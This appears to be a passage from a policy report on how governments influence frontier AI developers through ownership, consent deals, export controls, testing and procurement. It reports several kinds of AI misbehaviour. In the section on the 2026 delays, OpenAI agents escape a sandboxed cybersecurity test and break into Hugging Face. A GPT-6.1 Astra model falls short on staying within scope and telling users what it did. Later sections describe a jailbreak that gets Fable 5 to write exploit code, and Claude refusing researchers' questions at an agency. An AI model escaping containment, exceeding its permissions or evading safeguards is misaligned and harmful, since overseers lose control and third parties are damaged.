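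The bill also bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies, with no exception for safety. This could stop the commission from getting rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic to postpone their next models together, which might be the most useful thing a shared owner could do.

The bill also raises the question of who would control the commission. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* warns that the bill would politicise the industry. Dlouhy and colleagues report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has also stressed the risks of government ownership. The bill would let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in recent years the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from removal. The commissioners'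 five-year terms are not staggered, so a single president could choose all seven.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* predicts that government directors would slow innovation, which is partly what Sanders wants. A president with the opposite aim could appoint people who would speed it up. Trump, who thinks regulation could put AI companies out of business, would have little reason to choose commissioners who wanted longer tests.

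Another argument for ownership is that owners can learn what happens inside a company, but this access comes from a board seat. The fund's representatives on the board could ask about risks that no law requires a developer to report, including those of models that only the company's staff use. A 5% stake in OpenAI on the terms of the Intel deal, which included no board seat, would not give the government any test results. Government evaluators can get those results through testing agreements or legislation, without the state owning shares.

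### Dividends and delays

All of this assumes that a public owner would want to use its power to make AI developers more cautious. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) pointed out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial incentive to help such companies grow.

Under the Sanders bill, voters would share that incentive. The fund could pay out 5% of its average value each year. If it was worth $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no money that it had paid in, but citizens' payments would shrink.

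| Event (invented) | Fall in yearly payments | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI permanently loses 10% of its $1.25 trillion value | $3.1 billion | $9 |
| All the companies lose 10% for three months | $8.75 billion | $26 |
| All the companies permanently lose 10% | $35 billion | $103 |

Few voters would notice the loss from delaying one model, and the bill softens temporary falls in the fund's value by averaging it over the months of the year. But if the whole industry slowed down lastingly, every household would see a smaller payment in return for preventing a disaster that might never have happened. The fund's large holdings in chipmakers and data centres would increase that loss.

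The fund would also need a source of cash, because under the bill no payment may require it to sell shares. If the money came only from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive its half. Many frontier developers are far from able to pay dividends. NDTV Profit put Anthropic's net loss at $80.7 billion, against $16 billion of sales in the first half of 2026. A commission under pressure to deliver the payments might want new models on sale sooner. But the same pressure could leave developers less money for compute, which would slow them down, so the effect on safety could go either way.

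### Regulating a company you own

A government that regulates a company it partly owns has less to lose from fines than from delays, because it receives the fines. If OpenAI paid a $10 billion fine and its value fell by the same amount, a government with a 5% stake would collect $10 billion and lose $500 million on its shares. With a 50% stake, it would lose $5 billion on its shares and still gain $5 billion overall.

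Unlike a fine, a delay brings the state no payment. If delaying a model lowers OpenAI's value by $50 billion, a 5% stake loses $2.5 billion and a 50% stake loses $25 billion. An official who cares about the portfolio should therefore prefer fining a company after an accident to delaying the model that might cause it.

Evidence from other industries suggests that public ownership can weaken regulation. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the American political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities. They used records on more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act (2000 to 2011) and more than 4,200 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act (2010 to 2013).

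| Public facilities compared with private ones | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9% more likely to break the rules, 20% more likely to do so seriously | 14% more health violations, 29% more likely to break monitoring rules |
| Penalties after a violation | 1% less likely to receive a punitive sanction, 20% less likely to be fined | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

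Konisky and Teodoro argue that a public utility often has more trouble paying for improvements than a private one, because it may need voters or politicians to approve higher charges. It can also appeal to politicians for lenient treatment, and the public pays its fines. The funding problem hardly applies to OpenAI, which can raise billions from private investors. The other two points apply better, especially to a company whose dividends go to every voter.

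More basically, the study is limited as evidence about AI because the regulators usually did not own the facilities they regulated. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, while state and federal agencies enforced the rules. The study therefore shows leniency by one government toward another, and most of the differences in enforcement were small.

Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied a closer case in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006). In the 15 countries that then made up the EU, many governments still owned shares in the former telephone monopoly while a national regulator set the fees that new competitors paid to use its network. Using data from 1997 to 2003, they found that public ownership was associated with higher fees, which favoured the partly state-owned company. The effect was weaker where the regulator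 was more independent of the government.

A government that owns shares in an AI developer faces a similar financial temptation. But judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is very different from setting telephone fees, and ignoring that danger would risk much more harm than overcharging a competitor. As a remedy, the study suggests separating the officials who hold the shares from those who enforce the rules.

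The American government has dealt with a similar conflict of interest before. The Minerals Management Service, a federal agency, both collected royalties from offshore oil drilling and oversaw its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government split these tasks between separate bodies. The agency owned no shares in the oil companies, but royalties gave it, like a shareholder, an interest in more production. It also lacked money and expertise, so the conflict of interest was only one cause of its weak oversight.

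Sanders's bill would put the commission in the Treasury, while the main federal body for testing AI models is in the Commerce Department. That formally separates ownership from testing, though both departments answer to the president. If Commerce held the shares, as it does with Intel, it would be testing models whose success raised the value of its own holdings.

### Confidential test results and share trading

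A government that tests models also learns valuable information that other investors lack. For example, federal evaluators might find a serious flaw in Anthropic's next model, and the company might privately agree to postpone it. If the Treasury sold Anthropic shares before the company announced the delay, the buyers would overpay.

A private fund with a duty to keep the test results secret would probably break insider trading law by trading on them. But the main American law on securities trading generally does not apply to federal departments, or to officials acting for them, unless a provision names them. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that officials may not use confidential government information to trade for themselves. So the Treasury might be allowed to make a trade that would be a crime if an official made it for personal gain, but other investors would soon stop trusting a market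 where the government could sell shares after seeing secret test results.

One solution is to decide on share sales in advance. When the Treasury sold its shares in the bank Citigroup in 2010, it used a prearranged trading plan and paused sales before the bank announced its results. A stricter solution is to keep test results from everyone who manages the shares, but then the public owner could no longer use the evaluators' findings to decide how to vote.

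The prohibition covers trading and passing on tips, but does not stop a shareholder from using what it knows when it votes. The fund in Sanders's bill could therefore use test results more freely if it never sold its shares. OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund would have to buy and sell to keep its investments diversified, so it would need a stricter barrier between its managers and the evaluators. Even with that barrier, other investors might take any large sale of a developer's shares as a sign that its latest model had failed a government test.

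## The conditions California and Delaware set for OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware own no shares in OpenAI, but in October 2025 they got the company to accept written terms on who may stop the release of a model. OpenAI needed both states' attorneys general not to oppose a change to its corporate form, and they asked for safety terms in return. Unlike the plans for public ownership, this required no donated shares and no new law.

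### A consent that nobody else could give

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later put its commercial work into a subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would partly own but no longer control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025).

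In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so Attorney General Kathy Jennings represented all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California Attorney General Rob Bonta supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. Either attorney general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring.

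OpenAI also had a deadline because SoftBank, which had led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not change its structure by the end of the year. If a lawsuit had run past that deadline, OpenAI could have lost some of the money even if it had won the case. OpenAI had no substitute for either attorney general's consent, whereas another investor would replace a fund that withdrew from a popular funding round.

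In 2025 OpenAI gave up the most disputed part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. But more than 50 Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had petitioned Bonta to halt the plan, and Elon Musk was suing the company, so it is uncertain how much of the reversal the states caused. Their influence on the detailed terms is much clearer, because OpenAI promised them those terms in exchange for their consent.

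### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's office and OpenAI set out their agreed terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27. The next day, Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection with largely the same conditions. The table lists the main terms of the California agreement.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Directors | The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, as long as the foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N |
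| Safety and security | On these matters the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the foundation, oversees safety in the development and deployment of models, and gets "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area |
| Halting a release | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds |
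| Committee chair | The chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors receive |
| Another separate director | Within a year, at least one more foundation director serves only on the foundation's board |
| Meetings | Members of a foundation committee are available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers every quarter or more often |
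| 21 days' notice to Bonta | Before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California |
| Other notice to Bonta | Before any material change to the committee's authority |
| Public reports | At least once a year, on progress towards the mission |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves release decisions to the chief executive, but the committee can overrule them without winning a board vote. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

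The rule on safety decisions is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance its mission against profit. If OpenAI's directors released a dangerous model early to protect the share price, they would break the company's charter. A breach would be hard to prove, partly because OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety and security issue. Skipping a test for biological weapons risks is clearly one, but directors could present moving a launch forward by a month as a commercial decision.

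The restructuring left the foundation with a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft held roughly 27%, so employees and other investors had about 47%. The foundation's share has since shrunk. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring, calculates that it fell to 22.3% if all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 bought new shares. This dilution does not affect the foundation's control, which comes from the Class N shares.

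But the foundation does have a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. By the same calculation, its stake was worth about $190 billion, so a 10% fall after a delayed release would cost it $19 billion that it could have spent on charity. The terms require the committee to ignore this loss. California and Delaware took no shares, so they face no such loss.

### Who can enforce the terms

The California memorandum is a contract, and disputes over it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It ends only if both sides agree in writing. The only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, so a victim of an unsafe model probably could not sue under it. In Delaware, Attorney General Jennings made the commitments a condition of her statement and can also rely on her general powers over the state's nonprofits.

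Under the memorandum, Bonta can require that the committee have the power to stop a model, but he cannot require the committee to use it. He also cannot order a test or block a release himself. By contrast, the American government's golden share in U.S. Steel lets officials directly block the decisions it lists.

The foundation's control could also end before the contract does, because its own board decides whether to give up the Class N shares. If giving them up counted as a change of control, Bonta would get 21 days to review the plan at the foundation's expense. He could also ask a court to intervene, but the memorandum does not explicitly give him a veto.

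OpenAI also promised to put the committee's right of approval in a separate contract between the foundation and the company, and to give Bonta a copy. That contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check which actions need approval or whether the committee still has that right.

### The committee's part in the delays of 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony shows that a body outside the company's management has affected when models come out. The states kept the committee with the foundation and put its power into a contract, but the testimony does not establish how much the attorneys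 general contributed to its influence. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, and the public part of the testimony names neither the models nor the dates, so the delays may have come before the agreements.

A much harder case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed computing environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed a server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

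The power to halt a release could not have prevented the damage, which happened before any release. The committee's wider approval right might have covered the decision to resume testing, but only if someone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of early September Not For Private Gain had found no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company.

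In August OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model until it could move that work to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI attributed the pause to its own security requirements, and neither the committee nor an attorney general is known to have asked for the pause.

The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September not to release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Her explanation did not mention the committee. The committee may have reviewed the decision privately, but the test results Jain described are enough to explain the decision. Earlier that month, Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging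 Face attack, which gave OpenAI another reason to be careful. The investigation was a law enforcement action that he could have taken without the 2025 agreement.

### California goes to court

Around the beginning of October, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The memorandum already entitled him to regular meetings and to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but these rights evidently did not get him everything he wanted. When he sued on November 16, his office complained that OpenAI still had not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

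The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. A year earlier, the state had relied on the Foundation to keep the company safe. The complaint makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. California can bring these claims against any business, so it did not need the memorandum to sue.

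California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements to the public, but an order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more than the penalties.

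OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It cited its stronger safeguards and published technical reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

California brought the case even though it profits from OpenAI's success. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The first term of the 2025 memorandum reflects this interest by keeping both of OpenAI's headquarters in California. A state can evidently lose a lot from a developer's decline even if it owns no part of the company.

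### Were the terms too weak?

Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the foundation's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter's testimony about the two delays is partial evidence against this view. But of the foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter also serve on the company's board, and six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. The directors who serve on both boards supervise decisions for the foundation that they may have approved for the company. By early September, OpenAI had not named the second separate director, due in late October, or published its first annual report.

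Jennings defended the structure that came out of what she called a "long and intensive negotiation", saying it requires safety and security to come first. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

Much of the disagreement depends on what each side compares the deal with. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled everything its subsidiary did, and its duty to the mission applied to all of it. Afterwards, shareholders' interests counted too, except on safety and security. The deal therefore weakened the nonprofit, but under OpenAI's first plan it would have lost control altogether. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) makes both comparisons, calling the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on that plan.

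The attorneys general could have refused any restructuring. If they had won in court, the nonprofit would have kept more of its authority, but if they had lost, OpenAI might have restructured on worse terms.

### Consent in exchange for safety terms

A government can trade its consent to a transaction for safety terms if the company needs that consent and would lose more from a refusal than from accepting the terms. The US government made a similar trade with Nippon Steel, though for jobs and investment. The terms must also fall within the official's legal powers. Jennings and Bonta could ask for safety terms because safe AI was part of the charitable purpose they were protecting. A competition authority reviewing a merger would struggle to justify requiring tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

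Few developers are likely to need this kind of consent. Anthropic, for example, was already a public benefit corporation when OpenAI was negotiating, and it had no charitable assets to convert. The attorneys general also had only one chance to refuse the restructuring, whereas the US government can reconsider the UAE's access to each new generation of chips.

OpenAI's planned stock market listing, in 2027 or sooner, may give California another opportunity to influence the company. If the listing requires weaker Class N rights, the foundation must notify Attorney General Bonta's office 21 days before it consents, and Bonta could threaten to sue while investors wait. If OpenAI leaves those rights unchanged, it may not need anything from California or Delaware.

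## Releases delayed, restricted or changed by governments that owned no shares

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI only when it restructured. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide just by sending a letter. Other governments that owned no shares have affected AI products through requests, tests, national blocks and purchasing rules.

| Government | Power used | What the developer changed | What it refused or disputed |
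|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Licence requirement for foreign users | Anthropic suspended two models, then added a safeguard | Disputed the danger but complied |
| Trump administration, June 2026 | Request | OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to selected partners only | Opposed making this the usual practice |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary testing | OpenAI and Anthropic repaired safeguards in 2025 | No known refusal |
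| Several governments, January 2026 | Blocks and investigations | xAI restricted Grok's image editing | At first kept the feature for paying users |
| Pentagon, from early 2026 | Exclusion from military supply | No known change to Anthropic's limits | Refused to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |

### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific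 details of the security concern. The company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They asked the model to examine software for flaws, and it identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

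Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, though its shares carry no ordinary vote. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the safeguards with the White House. Commerce Department export control chief Jeffrey Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress, according to S&P Global. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. If the newspaper was right, Amazon affected a release by going to the government, although its shares gave it no power over releases.

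Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. A senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government has not published an analysis that would let outsiders judge between the two accounts.

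On June 26 the Commerce Department partly lifted the restrictions, letting Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the rest on June 30, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

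Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to help with the tests, and compute for government research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

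On the four questions, this case is strong evidence that the government had leverage. It used a legal power, and Anthropic withdrew the models the same evening, naming the order as its reason. The case is much weaker evidence that the order made anyone safer. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique allowed only routine defensive work, and government testers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. The promise of earlier testing may matter more than the new classifier, because it applies to later models that could be more dangerous.

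The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work. With a published scale like this, both sides could have argued about specific criteria instead of "recklessness".

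### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Kessler said the letters did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

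Exported chips physically leave the country, but when someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the model stays on its servers and the user receives only its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that this counts as an export. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner is an export only if the technology itself is released to that person, and users never see the model's weights or code. The rules also treat cloud computing as a service outside their scope.

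The department could reply that users can extract part of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the rules also exclude the finished form of a program from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. And the department's ban covered citizens of every foreign country, while the rule it cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China.

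A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had decided whether they were lawful. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was understandable because wilful violations of export control law can lead to prison.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary process. A developer that took part could let officials examine such a model as much as 30 days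 ahead of its launch, and the two sides would together pick trusted partners to use it early.

The executive order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models, as Alston & Bird noted in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The Commerce Department then used its export powers to require licences for two models.

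The next major release was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI announced that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Bloomberg reported that about 20 partners got access (cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*) and that the government was approving access customer by customer (cited in The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI planned a general release in the following weeks but objected to this kind of process as a "long-term default".

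OpenAI had its own reasons for caution and said it had spent several weeks strengthening the models' safeguards. But it attributed the limited preview to the government's request, so the request almost certainly changed the release. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but a rival had just lost two models because of a letter, and refusing would have put OpenAI's own launch at similar risk. A few days later, the press reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake.

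When Representative Ami Bera later asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. The review is therefore formally voluntary, but a developer that skips it may face export controls, and a small state investor cannot make a comparable threat.

The government's method, unlike that of investors, leaves developers without clear rules. Kessler acknowledged that the June controls had not gone through an interagency review. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making policy through private letters to single companies, without rules that applied equally to everyone. A developer preparing its next model therefore cannot tell which test result would bring another letter.

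### Testing models in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has experienced testers but no power to stop a release. The government set it up in 2023 and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. A developer can give it a model for a few weeks, offer a restricted version or decline, and no law lets the institute demand more.

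This access has led to documented changes to safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in the systems that monitor requests. The same month, Anthropic wrote that government testers from Britain and the United States had found a jailbreak, which led the company to restructure part of its safeguards. Both companies attributed these changes to the tests, which is better evidence of a link than the dates alone. Neither company said the institute had delayed a release.

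In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. Anthropic had already limited the model to selected partners, so the published result cannot have caused that decision, although private results may have contributed.

The institute also tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Together with the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams, it spent thousands of hours looking for ways around them. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. In its June statements about the dispute, Anthropic did not credit the institute with any particular change to the model.

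The Commerce Department's letter shows that this testing gives Britain little control. A British government body had examined the safeguards, but an American order still cut off British customers three days after the launch. Read literally, the order also covered the institute's own British staff.

The institute does give developers credibility that they want. Customers and politicians are more likely to believe a government tester than a developer's marketing, and when Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it cited the institute's work as evidence that the safeguards were strong. A company would lose some of that credibility if the institute stopped testing its models or published a damaging result. But the institute needs developers' goodwill to get the next model early, and they may reduce its access if it embarrasses them.

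A law could remove that dependence by requiring developers to submit their models for testing. The officials who run the tests could report to a regulator with the power to block a model, instead of deciding on releases themselves. A developer could then not escape a bad result by withdrawing from the tests.

### Grok and its Gulf shareholders

In January 2026, regulators and xAI's state shareholders both had a chance to respond to misuse of the company's Grok models, which are built into Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, X had begun letting users edit other people's posted pictures with Grok. Many used it to make sexualised pictures of women, and some of children, without consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

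| Date in 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | India gives X 72 hours to act | X later removes posts and accounts |
| January 9 | Britain's regulator, Ofcom, is pressing X for an explanation | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying users |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | – |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | – |
| January 14 | California opens an investigation | X stops Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and announces further blocks where such images are illegal |
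| January 23 | Malaysia restores access | X has added safeguards |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation | – |
| February 1 | Indonesia restores access, with conditions | X has promised further measures |

The governments had different powers. Indonesia and Malaysia could order internet providers to block the service. Malaysia's regulator had first sent two notices and found X's reply inadequate because the reply relied mainly on users to report abuse. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and, in serious cases, ask a court to block its service.

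Bad publicity also put pressure on X. American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and advertisers had reason to worry. This pressure could explain why X restricted the tool at all, but publicity alone doesn't explain why X said it would block some images only where they were illegal. The conditions that Indonesia and Malaysia set for restoring access are further evidence that governments caused part of the change.

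The changes were incomplete. The first restriction kept the tool available to anyone who paid, which the British prime minister's office called insulting to victims. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the later changes, it still produced sexualised pictures for most of their requests, even when the reporters specified that the people shown had not consented.

The Qatar Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's MGX had owned shares in xAI since at least December 2024. On January 6, four days after India's demand, xAI named them among the investors in its $20 billion funding round. Neither fund appears to have commented publicly on the pictures, called for a change to Grok or made its investment conditional on one. Their governments do not seem to have blocked Grok either, although both countries ban pornography.

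This is the closest available comparison between state shareholders and regulators over one product. Regulators that owned no shares in xAI obtained restrictions within two weeks, while two state funds that were putting new money into it made no visible demand. The funds had little leverage over xAI because the round raised $5 billion more than its $15 billion target, so xAI could have met the target without them unless they together provided more than $5 billion. Musk also controlled the company, so they could not have outvoted him.

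Outsiders cannot see what the funds told Musk privately. Someone at MGX might have called him on January 13 without the call appearing in the public record. The comparison is therefore good evidence of what the two groups did in public, but only weak evidence that the shareholders had no effect.

The episode is also an easier test for regulators than a dangerous capability would be. Anyone could see the pictures, and many countries already had laws against them. A model that can help make a biological weapon may look harmless until someone uses it that way, and regulators would need expert tests to find the danger. National blocks would also protect people less. Blocking Grok made it harder for people in Malaysia to create such images, but blocking a model there would not stop criminals abroad from using it for cyberattacks on Malaysia. Only the developer's home government, or many countries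 acting together, could do much to stop those attacks.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

Three months before the Fable 5 order, another part of the US government, the Pentagon, had tried to make Anthropic remove restrictions on military use of Claude. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

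Anthropic refused to give up those limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, the first time the government had publicly applied the label to an American company. The dispute became public in February, when Hegseth and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering national security, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The law firm Steptoe dates the formal decision to March 3 in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

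Headlines about the court cases also seem to contradict each other, because Hegseth used two laws and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The laws are Section 3252, which covers military procurement, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude suppliers that pose a risk.

| Date in 2026 | Section 3252, court in San Francisco | FASCSA, appeals court in Washington |
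|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge blocks the designation for the time being | – |
| April 8 | – | Judges decline to suspend the designation |
| August | Judge finds the designation unlawful | – |
| September 25 | – | Judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | – | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| November 18 | – | Government opposes a rehearing |

Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that officials had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government. The majority in Washington did not dispute that the company had acted without bad motives, but held that FASCSA does not require them. An honest supplier can therefore still be a risk if its product might fail at a critical moment. The government had shown that Claude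 refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, too, required malicious intent.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for defence work, even though the other designation is unlawful. Press Rundown reported that the September panel delayed its decision, but this gives Anthropic little relief because the same court refused in April to suspend the designation. The government argues that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On November 20, Morse expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in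 three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

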